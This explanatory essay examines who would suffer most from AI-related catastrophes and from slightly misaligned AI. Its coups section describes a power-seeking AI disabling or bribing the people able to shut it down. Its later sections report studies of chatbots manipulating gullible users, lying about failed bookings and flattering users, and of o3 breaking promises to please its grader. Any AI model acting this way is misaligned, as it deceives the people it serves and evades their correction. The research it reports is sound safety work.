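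If some trade continued, fewer people might starve overall, but rich countries could outbid poor ones for the remaining food. Rich households would likewise outbid poor ones. Money would matter most in a famine where some food was still for sale. In 2020, more than 700 million people were undernourished even though the world grew more than enough food for everyone.

### Deaths from COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better guide to disasters that most institutions survive. Many countries lacked the tests to identify its victims, so researchers estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect in normal times. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, 2.74 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported.

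Lower-middle-income countries, which include India, had 53% of the excess deaths, according to PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. Only about two fifths of the world's people live in those countries. High-income countries had 15% of the deaths, close to their share of the population, and low-income countries had 4%, well below theirs.

This doesn't fit the idea that people suffer more the poorer they are. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled results from 79 countries, also found the highest rates in middle-income countries. Upper-middle-income countries had about 150 excess deaths per 100,000 people, lower-middle-income countries 133 and high-income countries 76. In Peru, almost twice as many people died as in normal times. Bulgaria, a member of the European Union, had the highest rate of any country over the two years, according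 to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*.

These estimates may miss some deaths in the poorest countries. Only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region had monthly death records, and Msemburi and colleagues call their figures for sub-Saharan Africa the least reliable. But the region also had a real advantage, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and Africa's population is young. Based on age, sex and existing illnesses, *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* estimated that 0.11% of infected people would die in western sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 1.07% in the rich countries of the Asia-Pacific region.

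Those estimates assumed good medical care for everyone. In practice, an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich one. So poor countries were protected by their younger populations, but weak health care took away part of that protection. Savings probably mattered too, since a street trader who stays home to avoid infection earns nothing.

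Unequal access to vaccines widened the gap in COVID-19 deaths between rich and poor countries. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries during the first months of vaccination. It estimates that vaccinating people as fast as some rich countries did would have prevented more than half of the deaths in that period. Getting the doses they actually received, but earlier, would have prevented between 6% and 50% of the deaths, depending on the country.

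COVAX, an international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, aimed to vaccinate 20% of their populations. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* estimates that meeting this target would have saved about 157,000 more lives, more than half of them in 25 low-income countries. This is far fewer than the other study implies, mainly because vaccinating 20% is a much lower standard than matching the pace of rich countries.

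Keeping the virus out also helped a great deal. Seven countries and territories had fewer deaths than normal over the two years, and six of them, including Japan, New Zealand and Barbados, are islands. The seventh, Mongolia, is landlocked and not rich. Geography and government policy could therefore protect a country that didn't have much money, at least for a time.

### Cyberattacks on hospitals and utilities

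On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were using AI to carry out stages of a break-in with little human involvement. Since at least October, their targets have included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined software for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models, and some attacks put services out of action, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers relied on old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. But AI makes such attacks faster because it can find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for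 years, as UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains.

The damage could become much worse. The NCSC expects criminals or foreign states to use AI to attack Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. An attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025, which Britain and EU countries blame on Russia, could have left 500,000 people without power if it had succeeded. Recent hacks linked to Iran affected water systems throughout the United States, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026).

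Rich countries may be hit first, since more of their services depend on computers and hostile governments have more reason to attack them. Within a country, the easiest targets are organisations with old or neglected systems. The NCSC warns that poorly protected organisations are falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A hospital or water company in a poor district probably has less to spend on security, but a large budget doesn't guarantee safety. Jaguar Land Rover lost more than $260 million after a cyberattack in 2025.

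Recovery would depend more clearly on income. If a town lost power for a week in January, a family with a car and some savings could move to a hotel. A family without them would stay in a cold house, throw away the food in the freezer and perhaps lose a week's wages. If an attack closed the local hospital, a rich patient could pay for treatment in another city.

Poor countries have some protection because many of their services still run on paper, but that protection shrinks as those services go digital. If attackers shut down the mobile money service M-PESA, for example, Kenyan families who rely on relatives' transfers in an emergency would be among the worst affected.

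### An engineered pandemic

Someone might use AI to design a more dangerous virus. Such a virus would probably reach rich, well-connected cities early, because so many travellers pass through them. As it spread, poor countries might fare worse than the COVID-19 figures suggest. Africa's young population helped because COVID-19 was much more dangerous to the old. A virus that killed young adults just as easily would remove this advantage, while the shortage of doctors and oxygen would remain. The influenza of 1918 did kill many young adults. In total it killed about 1% of the world's population, according to estimates that Msemburi and colleagues cite.

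AI might also help scientists design a vaccine within days, but companies would still have to manufacture it, and governments would decide who got the first doses. If companies and governments behaved as they did in 2021, rich countries would recover first. If a virus spread too quickly for any vaccine to help, people with stores of food and jobs they can do from home could avoid infection for longer than people who live in crowded housing and shop from day to day.

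A deadly and contagious enough virus could also kill so many doctors, farmers and electricity workers that no one could buy safety for long. As with nuclear war, the rich would lose most of their advantage only in the most extreme cases.

### Seizures of power

*AI-enabled coups* considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. The AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. With AI that capable, plotters would need far fewer of the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Established democracies could fall as well as weak ones.

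If someone took over a government, the first victims would probably be other powerful people. Whoever took over would have reason to arrest rival politicians, judges and generals, and may also seize rival companies, while a farm labourer might notice little on the first day.

But even when a dictatorship targets powerful people, most of its victims may be poor. Stalin had many of the Soviet Union's senior officers shot in the late 1930s, but the famine that followed his seizure of farms and grain earlier in the decade killed millions, mostly peasants. Rich people can also escape more easily if they have money abroad or a second passport. Those who stay may lose their property, but a poor family that depends on state benefits could lose its only income if the new rulers stopped paying.

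An AI that sought power for itself might also target powerful people first, because they would be best able to stop it. Staff could shut it down or retrain it, officials could cut off its electricity, and generals could attack its data centres. If it disabled or killed these people and then left everyone else alone, the powerful would suffer the most. This is perhaps the clearest reversal of the usual pattern, in which the underprivileged suffer most.

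Such an AI might instead find it easier to bribe powerful people than to fight them, because they have things it would want, such as computers, money and legal authority. They would then keep their privileges for a while, unlike people who had nothing to offer. If the AI later wanted land or water, a farmer who had seemed too unimportant to attack could lose both.

### Whose concern is it?

In the foreword to the World Bank's 2026 report on AI, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that poor countries should let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity" and focus on the more urgent question of whether they will again arrive late to a technological revolution. He notes that Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. He adds that progress in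 development is at a 75-year low and that nothing else on the horizon offers as much hope as AI.

This argument has considerable merit. A health ministry with a small staff can probably save more lives by introducing a cheap screening tool than by studying how an AI might seize power. It also has little influence over how American and Chinese companies train their models. And waiting does harm, as the estimates for high-yield crops showed.

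But Gill's advice is about extinction, and it works less well for smaller catastrophes. Poor countries could suffer badly from a pandemic or a collapse of the food trade that began on another continent. Because they have little influence, they also have a reason to seek more. The World Bank's own report finds that developing countries are systematically underrepresented in global efforts to govern AI outside the United Nations. If they leave the subject to rich countries, those countries will decide how much risk everyone has to accept.

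A risk can be unfair even if everyone faces it equally. An investor in an AI company accepts some danger in exchange for a possible profit, while a farmer in Niger faces the same danger without owning any shares or having a vote where the company is based. Gill could reply that the farmer may gain too, from better weather forecasts or medical advice. How much danger the farmer should accept for these benefits depends on whether they require the most powerful AI.

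Many ways of helping poorer countries benefit from AI seem compatible with guarding against catastrophe. Gill recommends small AI models that can run offline on almost any hardware, and he thinks most developing countries will benefit from these first. A government could adopt such models and still press for limits on the most powerful systems. It could also prepare for catastrophes in ways that would help in ordinary disasters, such as keeping food reserves, recording deaths promptly and making sure hospitals can work when their computers fail.

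## How could a slightly misaligned AGI harm people with the least voice?

The commenter in the 2022 discussion thought that even an AGI with slightly wrong goals would worsen the harms AI causes now. The effects of a small error in a goal can grow because a capable system keeps pursuing the goal after a weaker one would have stalled. The poor wouldn't necessarily suffer most, since a goal can leave out rich people too.

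### What "slightly" can mean

A city might let an AI plan its bus routes. The AI's goal might include travel time but omit whether a wheelchair fits through the doors. It might give some journeys too little weight, valuing a cleaner's at five in the morning half as much as an office worker's at nine. Or the AI might learn passengers' preferences from app ratings, which passengers without smartphones can't give. In each case, most of the goal is right and most passengers get a better service.

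One of these errors can turn into another. Passengers who never rate a journey don't affect the ratings, so the effect is the same as if the AI's goal left them out.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misalignment to the impossibility of specifying an objective completely and correctly. If that is right, every powerful AI will have goals that are slightly wrong somewhere, and where they are wrong matters a great deal.

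How misaligned an AI appears also depends on whom one counts. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures misalignment as the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population, whether people or AIs, have incompatible goals. Suppose an AI and 89 residents want a new road, but the ten residents whose homes stand in the way don't. The score is only about 18%, even though the AI's goal is completely opposed to what those ten people want, and it drops to zero if nobody counts them. The score can also take account of how much each issue matters to the people involved, but this requires someone to ask them.

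### Why an omission can be so costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot a goal that omits some of what the person cares about. The person cares about L attributes of the world, but the goal includes only J of them. The person would like more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The robot maximizes its score on the attributes in its goal.

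If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that is in its goal, so the state would not be final. The robot needs no hostility towards the person to do this.

Such an ending may be tolerable if the missing attribute can't fall far. The main theorem's condition for disaster is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to well-being and each adds less and less for the resources it takes as it grows. Then, for any level of well-being, the person ends up below it if a missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete goals need not end badly.

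Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in its goal. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If variety and well-being can fall to zero but no lower, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first and then falls, so a trial that ended early would have shown an improvement.

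One remedy is for the robot to leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This is hard to build because nobody can list everything the robot must not disturb. This remedy would also do little for people whose situation is already bad. The bus planner would have to preserve the poor service in a neglected district along with the good service elsewhere.

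The other remedy is for the person to watch what happens and regularly give the robot a new goal, made up of the attributes that are then most worth improving for the resources they take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't interfere when the person changes its goal. If the robot might destroy resources for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off at once. Combining both remedies eventually leads to the best achievable state.

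The theorem covers only attributes that are missing from the goal, not ones with too little weight, and it describes what happens if the robot never stops. It also involves only one person, who sets the goal, suffers from its gaps, and therefore has every reason to correct it. A ministry or company that sets a goal may never notice a loss that falls on somebody else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left the problem of combining many people's preferences to later work.

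### Ten groups and 100 units

A simpler example shows what happens when a goal includes everyone but weights one group wrongly. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of something useful, such as hours of medical care, among ten groups of equal size. It maximises

w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂) + … + w₁₀ ln(x₁₀)

where x is a group's share, w is its weight and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes an extra unit worth less to a group that already has many. The AI gets its highest score when one more unit would add the same amount wherever it went, and this happens when each group's share is proportional to its weight.

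With equal weights, every group gets 10 units. Suppose one group has few records, so the AI underestimates what care is worth to that group. The last column of the table shows a weaker AI that starts from equal shares and moves only a tenth of the way towards its preferred division.

| Weight of the poorly recorded group | Its share | Share of each other group | Its share under the weaker AI |
|---|---|---|---|
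| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 9.0 |

At a weight of zero, the strong AI takes all 10 units from the group and the weaker one takes one, even though both have the same faulty goal. This supports the commenter's view that a slight error could do more damage in a more powerful system.

The damage would also be hard to see in overall figures, because nine tenths of the population gain from the error, by up to 1.1 units each, and the total stays at 100. In a satisfaction survey, most people might well rate the AI a success.

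How small an error must be to be harmless depends on the rest of the goal. If the AI maximised the weighted sum of the shares without logarithms, a weight of 0.99 would leave the group with nothing, because every unit would score slightly more if it went to others. With the logarithms, the group still gets a share because its first few units add so much to the score.

The example makes the weaker AI look better than it should, though, because it starts from equal shares, which underprivileged groups rarely have. If the poorly recorded group started with only 2 units, a strong AI that gave it half the proper weight would raise its share to 5.3, while the weaker one would raise it to only 2.3. The group would lose from the strong AI only if its weight were below about 0.18. A slightly misaligned AGI could therefore treat poor people unfairly and still treat them better than the institutions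 it replaced.

### Models that learned to please

Language models provide evidence that training can produce goals that are close to the intended ones but harmful to some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down.

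In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs or using violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward it, and the chatbot learned to pick out those users and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. It could tell them apart because their character descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to do this when the descriptions differed in other ways.

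Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but it could backfire. When the chatbot booked travel, it had learned without this filter to lie that failed bookings had succeeded, and with the filter it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

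Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, but the experiment did not include real users. It is good evidence that a system can harm a small minority while serving nearly everyone else well. It is weak evidence about poverty, because the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent rather than poor, and wealthy people can be gullible or dependent too.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, so the intended goal was still there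 but had too little weight.

The update passed OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April and started to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI doesn't report which users suffered from the flattery, so we can't tell from this episode whether poor people were more affected.

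One possible fix is to collect feedback after users know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method in which the evaluator sees a simulation of an answer's consequences before judging it. Models trained this way served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate reactions. Delayed feedback would help people who liked bad advice when they got it, but not people who are never asked for feedback.

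### Serving the grader

More capable systems might avoid such mistakes by understanding people better, but that may not be enough, because a system can understand what people want without aiming at it. A system that can pass a medical exam can presumably work out that a poor patient wants to get well, but it may still pursue something else. A study of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 illustrates this difference.

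*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for "reward-seeking", in which a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, usually an automated process that scores its answers. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what they intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

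Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a test where they could finish the task only by breaking the promise. In a version of o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to be dishonest, but believing that honesty would be rewarded made it honest.

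*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports required by regulators. The late version also responded more to its belief about the grader in this test. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they are good evidence that further training can make a model respond more to its beliefs about the grader, even when it has learned that its developers want something else.

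How a reward-seeking AI treats people with little voice would depend partly on who grades it. Suppose a water company trains such an AI on ratings from customers who pay by direct debit. The AI would have a reason to help those customers, but none to help a family on a prepaid meter unless the grader also checked how that family fared. If the grader gave the family's welfare full weight, the AI's pursuit of reward could help them too, though perhaps only while the AI believed that someone was checking.

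### When the average overrides a minority

Even an honest grader has to combine the wishes of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people pick which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual method fits one reward model to everyone's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person this model represents a "mythical user".

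Suppose 90 users slightly prefer long answers, while ten who read on small, cheap phones badly need short ones. If everyone chooses consistently, the comparisons record 90 votes against ten but not how much the choice matters to each user, so the chatbot learns to write long answers.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) found a similar result in an experiment with film reviews. They simulated the preferences of a majority (80%) that wanted positive reviews and a minority (20%) that wanted short ones. The model they trained wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short.

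A larger experiment varied the ratio of two groups of simulated users and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the reward model did no better than a coin toss for the minority, and at ten to one it did worse. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the gap between the shared reward model and the one that would suit a particular group is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are and η is the group's share of the feedback. That share can be tiny even for a very large group. Most of the world's people live outside rich countries, but they will have little influence on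 a model that learns mainly from users in rich ones.

Averaging can fail even to produce high average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues calculate what share of the best achievable average a method can guarantee in the worst case. That share depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At β = 5, someone who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one more than 99% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, even the best possible method can then guarantee only about 40% of the best achievable average, because reliable choices reveal which answer people prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

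Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour. This is a worst case, and the usual result may be much better. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards and calls RLHF a "decent utilitarian aligner". (Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.) But a utilitarian aligner maximises average satisfaction, which can be high even when a small group is badly neglected.

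### Methods that protect the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorts users into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to suit the group it currently serves worst. They measured how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the trained model's answers won 45% or 46% of the time for the minority in three tests. With the new method, they won between 56% and 60% of the time, and the majority's results also improved slightly.

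Part of that gain may come from more balanced data. The paper describes the users who trained the new method as evenly divided between the groups, and a single reward model trained on an even division reached 52% to 54% for the second group. The new method scored two to eight percentage points higher, so fairer sampling and a fairer goal both seem to help.

Protecting only the worst-served group can make overall results worse, according to *APPA* (2026). Its alternative tracks how well the model has served each group and keeps adjusting the groups' weights. In most set-ups, this improved both the average result and the worst-served group's result. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise found that adjusting the weights improved results for the worst-served groups without reducing overall performance. In the ten-group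 example, this would be like raising the weight of the group that had only 1.1 units.

A newer method gives different answers to different groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, comparing each group's satisfaction with what the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given it. For the worst-served group, that mix was 8% better than the new method's choices, 28% better than those of a leading method that treats everyone alike, and only 12% better than choosing a coffee at random. Training on everyone's preferences had raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no training.

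The new method has a mathematical guarantee for every group named in advance, including groups that overlap, but the system must be able to identify each group's members. The guarantee is also weaker for groups that provide little data. Chatbots usually lack information about whether a user is poor, and the user may not want to provide it. Such information can also be used against people. Knowledge of which users were gullible enabled the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment to manipulate them, and a lender that knew who was desperate could charge them more.

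None of these methods determines which groups count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, asks whose judgments should define success and lists sampling and aggregation among persistent challenges. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that groups with too little weight in training may get less useful or less safe answers, even if nobody intends to discriminate.

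### Would the errors fall on the poor?

A slightly wrong goal harms the people it leaves out, and they are not always poor. The harm would fall mainly on the underprivileged only if low status made people more likely to be left out, which is true in some of the cases below but not all.

| What the goal neglects | Example | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| People with few records | An AI plans clinics from past appointments | Mostly poor people, who could not afford to attend |
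| People who give no feedback | An AI plans buses from ratings in an app | Mostly poor or old people |
| Needs without money behind them | An AI chooses which medicines to develop by expected sales | Poor people |
| Unusual tastes | A chatbot learns the most popular style of answer | Small groups at any income |
| Long-term interests | A chatbot learns to flatter | Lonely or gullible people at any income |
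| Property rights | An AI allocates homes by need alone | People who own large homes |

Poverty often keeps people out of records and feedback, and a goal based on spending inherently gives poor people less weight. The American hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it used spending to measure need. Developers often build systems around records, ratings and sales because these data are cheap to collect.

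Rich people can be missing from the data too. They may pay for privacy, use private doctors who share no records, or have an assistant deal with the chatbot. And in a country where most people are poor, an AI that averaged over a fair sample of the population would override the rich minority instead. But the sample usually consists of people who already use the product, and they live disproportionately in rich countries.

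Even if errors struck every income group equally often, they could last longer for the poor. Suppose an AGI's goal is equally likely to neglect any tenth of the population, ranked by income. If the poorest tenth needs a year to get the error corrected and every other tenth needs a month, the poorest tenth will suffer, on average, 57% of the months of neglect. The figures are invented, but the difference in speed is realistic. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model four days after the rollout started, and its customers could have gone to a competitor. The parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could not switch to another tax office, and many waited years for redress.

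Slow correction of an AGI's mistakes could be more harmful if many organisations used the same AGI. Today, a tenant whom one landlord's software wrongly rejects can apply to another. If every landlord relied on the same AGI, the same mistake would lead all of them to reject her. Correcting it once would help her with every landlord, which is easier than persuading a hundred of them, but somebody would first have to discover the mistake. As long as nobody rented her a flat, she could not reveal it by paying her rent on time.

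## What would a slightly misaligned AGI do where suffering is at stake?

The forum commenter thought that slight misalignment would worsen today's harms "particularly in suffering ethics cases", but didn't define the phrase. It could mean decisions about people who are already suffering, such as whom to treat first, how much pain relief to give, and how to care for disabled or dying patients. It could also mean suffering-focused ethics, a group of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering and usually count animals as well as people. In that case, the victims would include beings with no political voice, such as farmed hens and perhaps, one day, computer programs that can suffer.

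### Urgent care and scans

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how much a patient's background changes the medical advice that language models give (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's background but keeping the medical details the same. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations for these cases.

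UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors would consider appropriate. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones.

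The result for scans fits the commenter's claim best, because a tumour can go undetected without a scan. For the other results, more care isn't always better, because an unnecessary procedure can injure a patient and a doctor who suspects a mental illness may stop looking for a physical one. Changing the instructions given to GPT-4o, one of the models, reduced the bias in 67% of cases but did not remove it.

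A smaller test in 2026 found errors that mostly favoured poor patients. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) repeatedly gave three cheaper models the same patient, who had had two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can mean dangerous pressure inside the skull, so anyone with them needs an urgent examination. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 73% of patients who were uninsured or lived in public housing to the emergency room, but only 23% of those who mentioned living in a nicer postcode. It rated the symptoms as about equally severe in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent every uninsured patient and 63% of those with private insurance.

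Gemini's advice also varied with the patient's ZIP code (an American postcode) when the patient revealed nothing else about money. Across six pairs of rich and poor areas, it sent 75.1% of patients from the poor areas to the emergency room and 63.7% from the rich areas. The other two models showed no reliable effect. In 2,100 answers to patients who had given a ZIP code, Gemini never mentioned income, cost or location, so a doctor reading its explanations would not have noticed the difference. Telling Gemini to ignore where patients lived roughly halved the gap.

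Wong suspects that the models assume poor patients can't get a follow-up appointment. If so, the assumption helped poor patients here, while richer patients too often got the wrong advice. With milder symptoms, the same assumption could send uninsured people to the emergency room unnecessarily and leave them with the bill. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so nobody knows how often each kind of error would occur.

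### Pain relief and care of the dying

Pain is a good test of bias because doctors can't measure it with a scan or blood test and have to judge how much to believe a patient. American doctors give less pain treatment to ethnic minority patients than to white patients. Hoffman and colleagues found that half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors believed false claims about how Black and white bodies differ, and that those who did rated Black patients' pain lower.

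Recent models don't seem to have copied this bias. Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some in several configurations, in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They used 50 cases written by a clinician and six of their own, and varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing only the name. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences between a white man and another patient was statistically significant. The few that stood out within a single model favoured Black patients. On the clinician's cases, pain ratings never differed by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The test was less precise about opioids, the strongest painkillers, so it can't rule out modest differences in who gets them.

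The models differed far more from one another. For the same white male patient, one recommended the high dose of an opioid in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. The clinician chose the low dose in all 50 cases. A hospital's choice of software could therefore affect a patient's pain relief much more than the patient's race does. If poor districts bought worse software, their patients could get worse treatment even if no model treated anyone differently because of who they were.

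*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an earlier study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews tested several newer versions of Qwen and found no reliable difference between the sexes. The two studies used different cases, so the contrast doesn't prove that Qwen improved.

Results were worse in palliative care (the care of people with serious illnesses), but the model was older and the questions were harder. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with two sets of questions. The first had 100 deliberately provocative questions, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate pain better. The second had 84 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three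 palliative care specialists rated the answers for bias. They reported it in 33% of ratings for the first set and 26% for the second.

In one pair, a doctor asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain. GPT-4o's answer was yes for both the white and the Hispanic patient, but for the Hispanic patient it included advice about cultural factors and fears of addiction. All three specialists considered this a stereotype, and two thought it might lead a doctor to withhold the drug. A busy doctor might ignore such a subtle error. But it is close to what "slightly misaligned" suggests, because the main recommendation was right and the wrong detail applied to only one group.

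The results for income are mixed. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended fewer scans for low-income patients, while Wong found that models sent poor patients to the emergency room more often. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income and insurance affected the Chinese models' answers, and that Qwen more often suggested transferring uninsured patients. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the commenter's: models can treat equally sick people differently, but the direction of the difference depends on the model and the decision.

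### What is a year of life with a disability worth?

An AGI that ran a health service would have to compare different benefits, such as a hip replacement for one patient and a few more months of life for another. Health economists often do this with quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. If a disability has a weight of 0.8, 20 years of life with it count as 16 QALYs. To get the most benefit for its money, a health service would choose the treatments that produce the most QALYs per dollar.

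Suppose two patients, one of them disabled, will die without a treatment that only one can have, and either would live another 20 years with it. If a year with the disability counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, the disabled patient gains 16 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and the other gains 20. Under a rule that maximizes QALYs, the patient without a disability gets the treatment. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, since the disabled patient has already had one misfortune and is then denied treatment because of it.

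Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, defend the method. They argue in part from John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be either patient, they argue, would choose the rule with the greatest expected benefit. Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption that some lives are worth less than others. He argues that a person behind the veil could reasonably reject it too, for instance from fear of being the one the rule leaves to die. *The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014) replies that the rule prefers treatments that help their patients more, and that the unfairness lies in the world rather than in the rule.

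Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord offer a more cautious defence in *Bubbles under the Wallpaper*. They argue that favouring healthy patients is one of four unpalatable consequences, and that no way of setting priorities can avoid all four. For example, if a year with a disability counted for as much as a year without it, the disabled patient would no longer get lower priority, but curing the disability would seem to achieve nothing.

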